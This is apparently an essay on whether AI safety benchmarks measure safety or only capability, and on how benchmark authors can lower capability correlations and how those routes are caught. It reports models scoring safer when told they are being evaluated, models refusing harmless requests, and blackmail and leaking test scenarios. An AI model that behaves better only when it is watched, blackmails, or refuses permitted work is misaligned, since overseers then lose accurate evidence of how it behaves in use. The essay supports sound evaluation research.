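Both tests used OpenAI models as graders, but this probably explains little of the agreement between them. A Gemini model's jailbreak grades correlated at 0.98 with the original ones, and replacing AgentHarm's score with a refusal rate judged by Gemini lowered the partial correlation only to 0.67.

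The single role-play prompt, with its ceiling, had given only +0.50. In the later version with three prompts, the individual partial correlations were 0.44 for the role-play prompt and 0.70 and 0.62 for the other two. Averaging away noise cannot explain why two single prompts had much higher correlations than the third, so the ceiling is the likelier reason for the role-play prompt's lower correlation.

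Ceilings like this are common. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva et al., 2026) reports that 67 of 77 models scored above 0.95 on 1,000 harmful prompts from Anthropic. The paper's statistical model, which weights items by difficulty and discrimination, still gave those 67 models widely varying ability estimates. But a model that scores 0.999 has failed about one item, so its place near the top depends on very few answers. Results on harder items would be better evidence that such models differ.

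### Comparing versions of one model

An author can change a model's safety and check whether the benchmark score changes. This means comparing versions of the same model with and without a safety intervention, which should leave capability about equal, and then comparing models of increasing capability that had the same safety training. If the benchmark measures safety, its score should change more with the intervention than with capability.

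In the variance model, raising the target property by one standard deviation raises the score by *b*, and raising capability by one standard deviation raises it by *a*.

| Version of the benchmark | Change from the safety intervention | Change from more capability |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Less dependence on capability | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Added error | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Added style trait | 0.4 | 0.8 |
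| Added style trait, when the intervention also changes style | 2.4 | 0.8 |

Adding error makes both changes harder to detect, but with enough runs the author would still find that capability matters twice as much. Only the honest redesign passes for the right reason. In the last row, the benchmark passes because the intervention also changed a trait unrelated to the target property.

Gautam and colleagues carried out the safety half of this test on Qwen3.5 models of 4, 9 and 35 billion parameters. They compared each model with a version of the same size that lacked its refusal behaviour. In each of eight Norwegian scenarios, one language model played the user and another graded the conversation. The AUROC, here the chance that a run of the safer version scored higher than a run of the other, was between 0.89 and 1.00 for every size and every reliable combination of user and grader. The score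 clearly responds to refusal, but although each version was run ten times, the test covered only three pairs of models, all from one family.

The score also varies with model size. Among the versions with safety training intact, which differed only in size, the choice of model accounted for 86% of the variance left after removing the effects of user and grader. Gautam and colleagues cite this as evidence that the score depends mainly on the model under test, but it is also a reason to doubt that the score is independent of capability. The 86% cannot be compared directly with AUROC, so it does not show whether size or refusal matters more.

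Their case study for public-sector purchasing compared two model families, Borealis and Gemma 3. Borealis scored 4.6% at 1 billion parameters and 43.7% at 27 billion, but it never led a Gemma 3 model of the same size by more than 14.2 points. Most of the gain with size came below 12 billion parameters. Some of that gain may reflect real safety, since a model that misunderstands a question about healthcare can give dangerous advice. But the same scoring method can clearly separate models with refusal behaviour from those without it and still produce scores that closely follow capability.

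Gautam and colleagues also tried the paired comparison on Petri, an automated auditing tool that Anthropic released in 2025 with 38 default scores. Its "concerning" score separated the safe and altered versions almost perfectly (AUROC above 0.99). Two other scores, for "admirable" and "unprompted bizarre" behaviour, failed parts of their checks. These failures are useful evidence that the procedure can reject a score, but Gautam and colleagues have not yet tried it on scoring methods built to be worthless.

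Test conditions also affect the result. With one grader, replacing the model that played the user with a more capable one lowered AUROC for the smallest pair from 0.97 to 0.89. The more capable model lowered the safe version's scores towards the bottom of the scale, leaving little room to separate them from the other version's. An author should choose the test conditions before seeing which ones separate the versions most clearly.

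The main weakness is that the intervention, removing refusal behaviour, is a large and specific change that a program would detect just by counting refusals. Gautam and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison covers only differences in refusal training and that they did not address whether models recognise when they are being tested.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues gave models a prompt saying that an evaluation was under way and telling them to be as cautious as possible. Estimated ability on HarmBench rose by a median of 1.69 units, enough to raise a 50% chance of passing an item with a discrimination of 1 to 84%. The models' behaviour outside the test had not changed. A benchmark's author could include such a prompt as a control. If the prompt raised scores as much as real safety training did, the scores would be poor evidence of safety in use.

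### Three factors in eight safety benchmarks

A benchmark that measured only how readily models refuse could pass every test described so far. Its scores would be repeatable, agree with other refusal benchmarks, and change when someone removed a model's refusal behaviour. If readiness to refuse were unrelated to capability, the benchmark would also meet the decorrelation criterion. An author therefore has to identify which trait the scores measure.

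*Factor analysis* is a method for finding a few underlying traits that can reproduce the correlations among many tests. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues applied it to eight safety benchmarks, using 134 models with complete results. One factor explained 47% of the variance in the models' abilities, two explained 69%, and three explained 77%.

| Factor | Benchmarks | How the benchmarks score answers |
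|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB, and OR-Bench-Hard in reverse | Language models |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | A text-similarity model; a classifier |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | Matching of set phrases |

HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which both test refusal of harmful requests, correlated at 0.89. Both correlated negatively with OR-Bench-Hard, so models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more requests they should have answered. Refusal strictness was almost unrelated to the truthfulness factor (0.01) and moderately related to contextual harm (0.65).

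The number of factors is uncertain. One standard test indicated three and another indicated two. An analysis of individual items favoured two by one criterion and showed smaller gains from adding a third. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues are confident only that there are at least two, and they describe their factor names as unvalidated summaries.

The factors also line up exactly with the scoring methods, which is another reason to doubt their names. Language models grade all four refusal-strictness benchmarks and none of the others, and only the two contextual-harm benchmarks are scored by matching set phrases. AdvBench consists of direct harmful requests, so one might have expected it to share a factor with HarmBench. Scoring method could therefore explain part of the structure, but it is unlikely to explain the trade-off with over-refusal, since the same kind of grader produced scores that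 ran in opposite directions.

None of the eight benchmarks is a general capability test, so the analysis cannot show which factors are independent of capability. Truthfulness may not be independent, because TruthfulQA scores correlated closely with capability among the chat models of 2024.

The practical check is to run the same models on harmless requests. If the models that score as safest also refuse the most harmless requests, the benchmark probably measures refusal style. *Safety, or Just Capability?* ran this check on AgentHarm using XSTest, a set of safe and unsafe prompts that look alike. Claude 3 Haiku refused 60% of the safe prompts and had the second-highest AgentHarm score of the 18 models in the main comparison, so general caution may explain part of its score. Across the 17 models with complete data, however, AgentHarm safety had a correlation of −0.01 with over-refusal after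 adjustment for capability. This is evidence against refusal style as the main explanation, but 17 models are too few to rule it out.

### Several traits inside one benchmark

Even a single benchmark may measure several traits. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, examined four datasets that might measure a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. On three of them, almost every model passed almost every item. They tested the fourth, HarmBench, using 81 models' answers to 398 items.

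If one tendency explained the results, a statistical model with one ability per AI model should predict answers not used to fit it about as well as a model with several. Stewart and colleagues measured prediction error with log-loss, where lower is better. The best single-ability version scored 0.322, while a version with separate abilities for direct requests, requests set in a longer context, and requests for copyrighted text scored 0.258.

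Ability on copyright items correlated at only 0.45 with ability on direct requests. Stewart and colleagues suggest that reproducing a protected text depends mostly on whether a model memorised it. Larger models probably memorise more, so these items could pull scores down as capability rises and hide a positive relationship elsewhere in the benchmark. Stewart and colleagues did not test this, but an author could by reporting how each type of item correlates with capability.

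Even without the copyright items, separate abilities for direct and contextual requests predicted slightly better than a single ability did, with a log-loss of 0.278 against 0.293. All of these results depend on two language-model judges and on counting an answer as a pass only when both gave it a perfect score.

### Differences between developers

If safety scores differ between developers whose models are equally capable, something other than measured capability must be affecting the scores. *Safety, or Just Capability?* found such differences after adjusting for MMLU and GPQA, and no single company was responsible for them. When developers were left out one at a time, the effect size stayed between 0.41 and 0.69 for jailbreak resistance and between 0.27 and 0.39 for avoiding blackmail and leaking.

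The raw scores vary widely too. Among the more capable models, jailbreak safety ranged from 0.45 to 0.99, and safety in the blackmail and leaking scenarios ranged from 0.01 to 1.00. The standard errors of individual models' scores were far smaller than these ranges, so chance can't plausibly explain the variation. It may reflect differences in safety training, in skills that the adjustment misses, or in how readily each developer's models refuse.

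Stewart and colleagues found that some differences between developers can come from how a benchmark combines its items. When they matched OpenAI and Anthropic models on overall HarmBench ability, they found 13 items that one company's models still passed more often. When they matched models separately on direct, contextual and copyright items, only one remained. Two models with the same total may have failed different kinds of request, which makes the companies seem to differ on particular items.

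That explanation is not certain, because matching within a category uses the same items that the researchers were testing and can hide a real difference between developers. The study also had only 21 OpenAI and 11 Anthropic models, which limited its power to detect small differences. A benchmark author who cites differences between developers as evidence of safety should show that the differences appear within each type of item, and that the higher-scoring developer's models do not also refuse harmless requests more often.

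## Rules that limit the benchmark author's choices

Most ways of lowering a capability correlation depend on a choice the author makes after seeing some results. Rules that require the author to use someone else's models, capability index and analysis plan leave fewer ways to change the correlation, deliberately or by accident. Some of these rules are more burdensome than others, and an author can still get around each of them.

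### A common model panel

If all benchmark authors computed the correlation on the same models, none of them could lower it by picking models. The item-by-item results released with *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* could be a starting point. They cover 56 benchmarks and 53 models from 31 families, and the open models range from half a billion to 685 billion parameters. A benchmark author could run a new benchmark on some or all of these models and take their capability scores from the released data.

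This would take little enough compute that a university group could manage it. The original collection took about 1,050 hours on Nvidia H200 chips, or roughly 19 hours per benchmark for the whole panel. Agent benchmarks would take more compute, since the collection includes only single-turn tests and uses at most 1,000 items from each.

A public panel is vulnerable because authors can tune their benchmarks to it. In the earlier example of item selection, items that measured 0.30 below average on 26 models were only about 0.12 below average on new models. With a panel of 53 models, the gap on new models would be about 0.18, so more of the tuning would carry over.

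A funder or a government institute could guard against this by keeping a second set of models secret and running each submitted benchmark on it once. Repeated submissions would gradually reveal which items also lower the correlation on the secret models, so the institute would have to limit submissions and publish how many each author made. Authors could still guess many of the secret models, because the number of well-known models is limited.

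Developers can change or retire closed models. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* recommends recording access dates, exact settings and, where possible, checksums of the model's weights, because a label such as "GPT-4" does not identify the exact version. These records show which model an author tested, but they do not let others rerun the test after the developer has withdrawn the model.

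### A capability index fixed beforehand

Even with a common panel, the author can still choose what counts as capability. Perlitz and colleagues show how much that choice can matter, even among respectable references. AlpacaEval 2, a test of how well models follow instructions, had a rank correlation of 0.57 with MT-Bench and 0.82 with LMArena, although both references are supposed to measure similar abilities.

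They propose combining all the suitable references by averaging each model's win rate across them. Together with their advice on sampling models and judging correlations, this cut the standard deviation of their agreement results from 0.31 to 0.10. Their free software, BenchBench, recommends models to test and produces a standard report from the author's scores. Users can change its defaults, so a reader should check whether the author did.

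The rule also has to name the correlation formula. Kendall's tau, a rank measure based on pairs of models, usually gives lower values than a linear correlation. On the line Perlitz and colleagues fitted to their data, a tau of 0.40 corresponds to a linear correlation of about 0.55. An author could therefore get under a 40% threshold by switching from linear correlation to Kendall's tau, which takes a one-word change in the analysis code.

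The 17 capability benchmarks in the released data could supply a shared index. The researchers suggest that future work subtract the first principal component of the benchmark correlations. If that calculation includes their 39 safety benchmarks, subtracting the component could remove some of the safety differences it is meant to preserve. Using only the capability benchmarks would avoid this, but none of them tests agents, so the index would suit a question-answering benchmark better than one about tool use.

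### Frozen items and registered plans

Freezing the items before computing any correlation stops an author from dropping those that correlate most with capability. The author can prove that the items have not changed by publishing a hash, a short code computed from the file. Changing a single character in the file changes the hash, but the hash does not reveal the items.

Even honest authors need a record like this. The original R-Judge paper describes 569 records, but *Safety, or Just Capability?* found 571 in the public files. This audit identifies the exact version it used and publishes hashes, so other teams can check whether they have the same data.

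*Preregistration* extends the idea to the analysis. The author deposits a plan with an independent registry before collecting results, and the registry dates it so that readers can check which came first. *Over-optimism in benchmark studies and the multiplicity of design and analysis options* (2021), which concerns comparisons of statistical methods, suggests that researchers may often choose the design and analysis after seeing the results, when they should choose them before, and that readers have no way to tell. Registration requires little beyond writing the plan.

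*Safety, or Just Capability?* used a partial version of this approach, with hypotheses and rules written down before each stage of data collection. On 18 models, R-Judge specificity had an apparent link of 0.41 with safety in the blackmail and leaking scenarios. Under one rule, the researchers would pursue this link only if it stayed above 0.30. It fell to 0.23 on 25 models, and they ran R-Judge on no further models.

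They also predicted that the correlation between capability and safety in those scenarios would land between −0.20 and +0.25 on the expanded panel, with an interval that excluded the original −0.44. The estimate of −0.16 fell in that range, but its interval included −0.44, so half the prediction failed. That failure is some evidence that they wrote the prediction beforehand, but not proof, because they dated the notes themselves and planned each stage after seeing the previous one. They acknowledge both limitations and call all their analyses exploratory.

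A plan can also fix the pass criteria without specifying the data they will be applied to. *RehearsalBench* (2026), which tests whether models can predict the effects of changes in a company, compared 12 models' rankings on its benchmark with their rankings on real changes. On 29 October 2026, before running the benchmark, the researchers set the criteria as a rank correlation of at least 0.6 overall and at least 0.4 after removing any one model or data source. The correlation was 0.92 overall, at least 0.90 after removing any one model, and at least 0.73 after removing any one source.

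But they settled on the set of 33 real changes on 2 November, after they had the benchmark results. They disclose the dates, and there is no sign that they chose the set to improve the agreement. An author with worse motives could follow the same sequence and adjust the evidence without changing the thresholds.

Private trial runs are harder to prevent. An author can test ten drafts on the public panel, pick the one with the lowest correlation, and then freeze the items and register a plan. The official run will repeat a result the author already knows. An author could also register several plans and reveal only the successful one, unless the registry makes every plan public. Registration is most effective when the plan covers models that do not exist yet, but the author must then wait for developers to release them.

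Freezing items creates the risk that developers will train their models on the known questions. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* reports that 89% of the 210 safety benchmarks it reviewed use fixed data. If developers of weaker models train on the items most heavily, the capability correlation will fall even though no model has become safer in use. Keeping the items secret would prevent this, but it would also stop outside experts from finding wrong answer keys.

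### Raw scores, slopes and intervals

An author who subtracts capability from safety scores should publish both the raw and the adjusted scores. This takes no extra work, and it would show when the adjusted ranking puts a less safe model first. An author can still make the raw score less prominent by putting it in an appendix and the adjusted one in the abstract.

Publishing the slope as well as the correlation would expose two of the simplest tricks. The slope is how many points the safety score rises for a given rise in capability. In the variance model, the original benchmark's score rises by 0.8 for each standard deviation of capability. Adding noise lowers the correlation from 0.80 to 0.36 but leaves the slope at 0.8. Testing only models with 30% of the usual spread in capability lowers the correlation to 0.37, but the expected slope is still 0.8. Both tricks do make the estimated slope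 less precise.

Ren and colleagues treat a benchmark with a high correlation and a high slope as suitable for safetywashing. They found that TruthfulQA had a steeper slope among chat models than among base models. A benchmark author can make a slope look small by compressing the scoring scale. Comparing the slope with the effect of a known safety intervention on the same scale would reveal the compression.

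A correlation also needs a confidence interval that accounts for related models. In a *cluster bootstrap*, the analyst draws whole model families at random, with replacement, and recomputes the correlation from every model in the families drawn. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. For a correlation of 0.40, the interval would run from about 0.15 to 0.60 if the 53 models were independent, but from 0.05 to 0.66 if they carried only as much information as 31 independent models, one for each family.

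Whether an author resamples models or developers can affect the conclusion. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, AgentHarm's adjusted correlation with jailbreak resistance was 0.59 higher than its correlation with safety in the blackmail and leaking scenarios. Resampling individual models gave an interval for this difference of 0.07 to 1.10, which excludes zero. Resampling developers gave 0.00 to 1.10. The calculation takes seconds on an ordinary computer, but someone has to decide which models belong to the same family. An author who wants a narrow interval could count a model and its distilled copy as unrelated.

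### Results under all reasonable choices

When no option is clearly right, as with how to score an invalid response, the author can run every reasonable combination of options and report all the results, a practice called *multiverse analysis*. Schilling-Wilhelmi, Alampara and Jablonka report in *Lifting the benchmark iceberg with item-response theory* that minor and usually hidden implementation choices can change how benchmarks rank models. When Sha and Zhao randomly weighted the six tests on the Open LLM Leaderboard, the top model changed 38% of the time.

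The R-Judge results are a small example. They cover three scores, two capability tests and ten sets of models. The ten sets are the full panel of 20 models and nine smaller panels, each of which leaves out one developer.

| R-Judge score | Correlation with MMLU | Range without one developer | Correlation with GPQA | Range without one developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.76 | 0.72 to 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.55 to 0.78 |
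| Balanced accuracy | 0.71 | 0.66 to 0.82 | 0.49 | 0.42 to 0.67 |
| Specificity | 0.16 | 0.04 to 0.32 | 0.07 | −0.24 to 0.21 |

Of these 60 analyses, 40 give a correlation above 0.40 and 20 give one below it. Only the scoring rule affects which side of 0.40 the correlation falls on. Changing the capability test or removing a developer never does. An author who reported only specificity would be hiding the only choice that changed the outcome.

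A multiverse analysis takes little compute when the author has stored the models' responses, because they only need rescoring. Trying other prompts or answer formats requires new runs, which multiplies the compute needed. The author also decides which choices count as reasonable. Adding ten minor variants of specificity to the table would make most of the results fall below 0.40. Reporting which choice changes the correlation is therefore more informative than reporting the average or the share of results that pass.

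### Rechecks on later models

Regular rechecks would show whether a correlation still holds for newer models, and would catch authors who tuned their items to the original panel. At the released collection's average run time, adding one model to all 56 benchmarks takes about 20 hours on one chip. The maintainers of a shared panel could do this a few times a year, but an individual author has little reason to run a check that can only damage a published result.

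The researchers who collected the data repeated their analyses separately on 27 models released before October 2024 and 26 released afterwards, and their main findings held for both groups. This is reassuring about broad patterns, such as safety benchmarks agreeing less than capability benchmarks do, but any one benchmark's capability correlation may still have changed.

Freezing a benchmark's items conflicts with the sensible aim of keeping it up to date. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* recommends revising benchmarks continually, with help from the communities affected by the harms. An author could use these revisions to remove items whose scores have begun to correlate with capability. Numbered versions would limit this if the author ran the same models on the old and new items and published both correlations.

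The table sets the main ways of lowering a correlation against the check most likely to expose each one.

| Route to a lower correlation | Check that exposes it | Remaining loophole |
|---|---|---|
| Adding noise or using few items | Reliability and slope | Repeating only the grading, which overstates reliability |
| Subtracting capability | Raw scores beside adjusted ones | An index that omits the relevant skills |
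| Filtering items | Frozen items, tested on later models | Private trial runs before the freeze |
| Choosing models | A common panel | Tuning the items to that panel |
| Changing the scoring rule | Results under all reasonable rules | Leaving a rule off the list |
| Averaging opposed tests | A separate correlation for each test | Mixing opposed items within one test |
| Rewarding a style, such as refusing readily | Harmless requests, run on the same models | Training models to recognise the harmless test |

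### Whether norms survive

All these rules work only if people follow them, and Ren and colleagues doubt that people will. Their main example is image classification. Early research on *corruption robustness*, the ability to recognise blurred or otherwise degraded photographs, proposed metrics that controlled for general capability, but later work drifted toward tests that correlated more closely with capability.

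Ren and colleagues' other example is BBQ, a test of social bias. BBQ includes questions with a clear answer as a foil for the ambiguous ones, and performance on the clear questions correlates with capability. Google DeepMind nevertheless reported results on the clear questions as a safety metric for its Gemma models. Ren and colleagues conclude that popular benchmarks put such norms under strong pressure, and that designers should build the control for capability into the metric itself. They give root-mean-square calibration error as an example.

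This has some merit. A developer who quotes a calibration error cannot leave out the control, because it is part of the number. The low correlation also did not change much in tests with other datasets or sampling temperatures.

The history of corruption robustness is evidence both for and against building a capability control into a metric. The abandoned metrics already controlled for capability, but researchers stopped using them, and a built-in control works only while people use the metric. The designer also makes the important choices once, for everyone. Calibration error, for instance, still gives a perfect score to a model that always states its average accuracy.

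Norms sometimes work, too. Ren and colleagues note that researchers who study the detection of unfamiliar inputs commonly compare methods on the same model, which controls for capability without a special metric. A designer who can separate safety from capability in the metric should do so, but should still publish the raw results in case the separation is wrong.

### What investment funds did with low correlation

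Finance has had a similar problem for longer. An investor can buy the whole stock market cheaply through an index fund, so hedge funds charge high fees for returns that do not come from market movements. A fund is easier to sell if its returns appear independent of the market, just as a safety benchmark is more impressive if its scores do not simply follow capability.

Clifford Asness, Robert Krail and John Liew of AQR, an investment firm, examined how a fund can look less correlated with the market than it is. Many funds hold assets that rarely trade, so the manager has to estimate their prices at the end of the month. If the estimates lag behind the market, the fund's reported returns will seem steadier and less correlated with the market.

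Suppose a fund simply holds the market but spreads each month's gain or loss evenly over that month and the next two. If *M* is the market's return in a month and *R* is the fund's reported return, then

$$R_t = \tfrac{1}{3}M_t + \tfrac{1}{3}M_{t-1} + \tfrac{1}{3}M_{t-2}$$

If the market's monthly returns are independent with variance 1, the covariance of *R* with the current month's return is 1/3. The variance of *R* is 3 × 1/9, also 1/3. The correlation is therefore

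$$\frac{1/3}{\sqrt{1/3}} = 0.58$$

although the fund holds nothing except the market. Mira Getmansky, Andrew Lo and Igor Makarov later modelled reported returns as weighted averages of this kind.

The remedy is to regress the fund's returns on the market's current and past returns and add the coefficients. Here they sum to 1, which is the fund's full exposure. Asness, Krail and Liew applied such methods to real funds and found that simple monthly estimates greatly understated the funds' exposure to the stock market.

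The delays may have been deliberate. *ps8 answers*, a solution sheet from the economist John Cochrane's website, separates rising markets from falling ones. When the market rose, a hedge fund index had a sensitivity of 0.34 to the current month's market return and 0.10 to those of earlier months. When the market fell, the figures were 0.54 and 0.69. Most of the effect of market gains appeared in the same month, while more than half of the effect of market losses appeared later, which the sheet calls "slow recognition of losses."

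Rechecking a benchmark on later models is like adding past market returns to the regression. Both are ways to look for a hidden relationship where it is likely to appear. ANLI, on which most models once scored at chance, may have such a relationship.

An important difference, however, is that a fund eventually sells its assets, and the sale price shows whether the earlier estimates were right. A safety benchmark has no equivalent check, because nobody can measure the target property directly. Noise and style traits may also keep a benchmark's correlation low on every future panel, whereas a fund's delayed loss has to appear at some point.

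Funds also provide a series of monthly returns, while a benchmark panel is a single set of related models. But fund data can be thin. A later AQR analysis used annual returns from 1994 to 2014 to reduce the effect of delays, which left only about 20 independent observations. It found that hedge funds had been only partly exposed to the stock market.

Researchers in finance have also looked for performance measures that managers cannot game. The Sharpe ratio divides a fund's average return above a safe interest rate by its volatility. A manager can raise it without any skill by selling insurance against crashes, because the fund earns small, steady premiums until a crash brings a large loss. William Goetzmann and colleagues (2007) designed a *manipulation-proof* measure that weighs large losses so heavily that a manager cannot expect to raise it by trading without information. The measure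 uses returns as reported, so it does not protect against stale prices.

A similar measure is possible for calibration because each answer is either right or wrong. The Brier score already rewards a model for reporting the probability it actually assigns to an answer. For a broader property, such as whether an agent is safe, a designer would first need agreed outcomes to score, which safety benchmarks lack.

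### A pass mark or a reported figure

A conference or funder could easily turn Ren and colleagues' 40% line into an entry requirement, though the researchers themselves do not propose rejecting every benchmark above it. The best argument for such a requirement is that disclosure may change nothing, as the case of BBQ suggests, while a benchmark that never passes review is less likely to become popular enough to misuse.

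A rule that passes benchmarks with a measured correlation below 0.40 would often give the wrong answer. On a panel of 53 independent models, a benchmark with a true correlation of 0.30 has about a 21% chance of failing, and one with a true correlation of 0.50 has about a 19% chance of passing. A stricter rule could require the whole 95% interval to lie below 0.40. To pass, a benchmark would need a measured correlation of at most about 0.14 on 53 models, or about 0.01 on 26. This rule would stop rewarding small panels, but it would reject many good benchmarks.

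Perlitz and colleagues prefer a relative standard for deciding whether two benchmarks agree. They count a benchmark as agreeing with a reference unless its correlation with that reference is more than one standard deviation below the average for other benchmarks. A rough version of this rule, applied to the correlations among Ren and colleagues' capability tests, would set the threshold at 53%. A relative threshold adjusts to the comparison benchmarks, but whoever chooses those benchmarks can move it.

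Any pass mark also rejects accurate measures of properties that depend on capability, such as an agent's ability to avoid destructive mistakes. The incentive to game the result is largest for authors whose benchmark has a correlation just above the threshold, because a small change to the items or the scoring rule is enough to pass. Perlitz and colleagues point out that a test of something new can mostly show that it differs from existing tests, but not that it is valid. A pass mark would treat that difference as sufficient.

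Disclosure would be a better entry requirement. A conference or funder could require every author to report the correlation on a common panel, with the raw scores, the slope and an interval by model family, and could ask for an explanation when the correlation is high. Developers who cite a benchmark with a high correlation would still need to show that safety improved by more than the gain in capability predicts. An author whose benchmark had a correlation of 0.75 could publish it and explain why the property depends on capability, and would have much less to gain from lowering the correlation.
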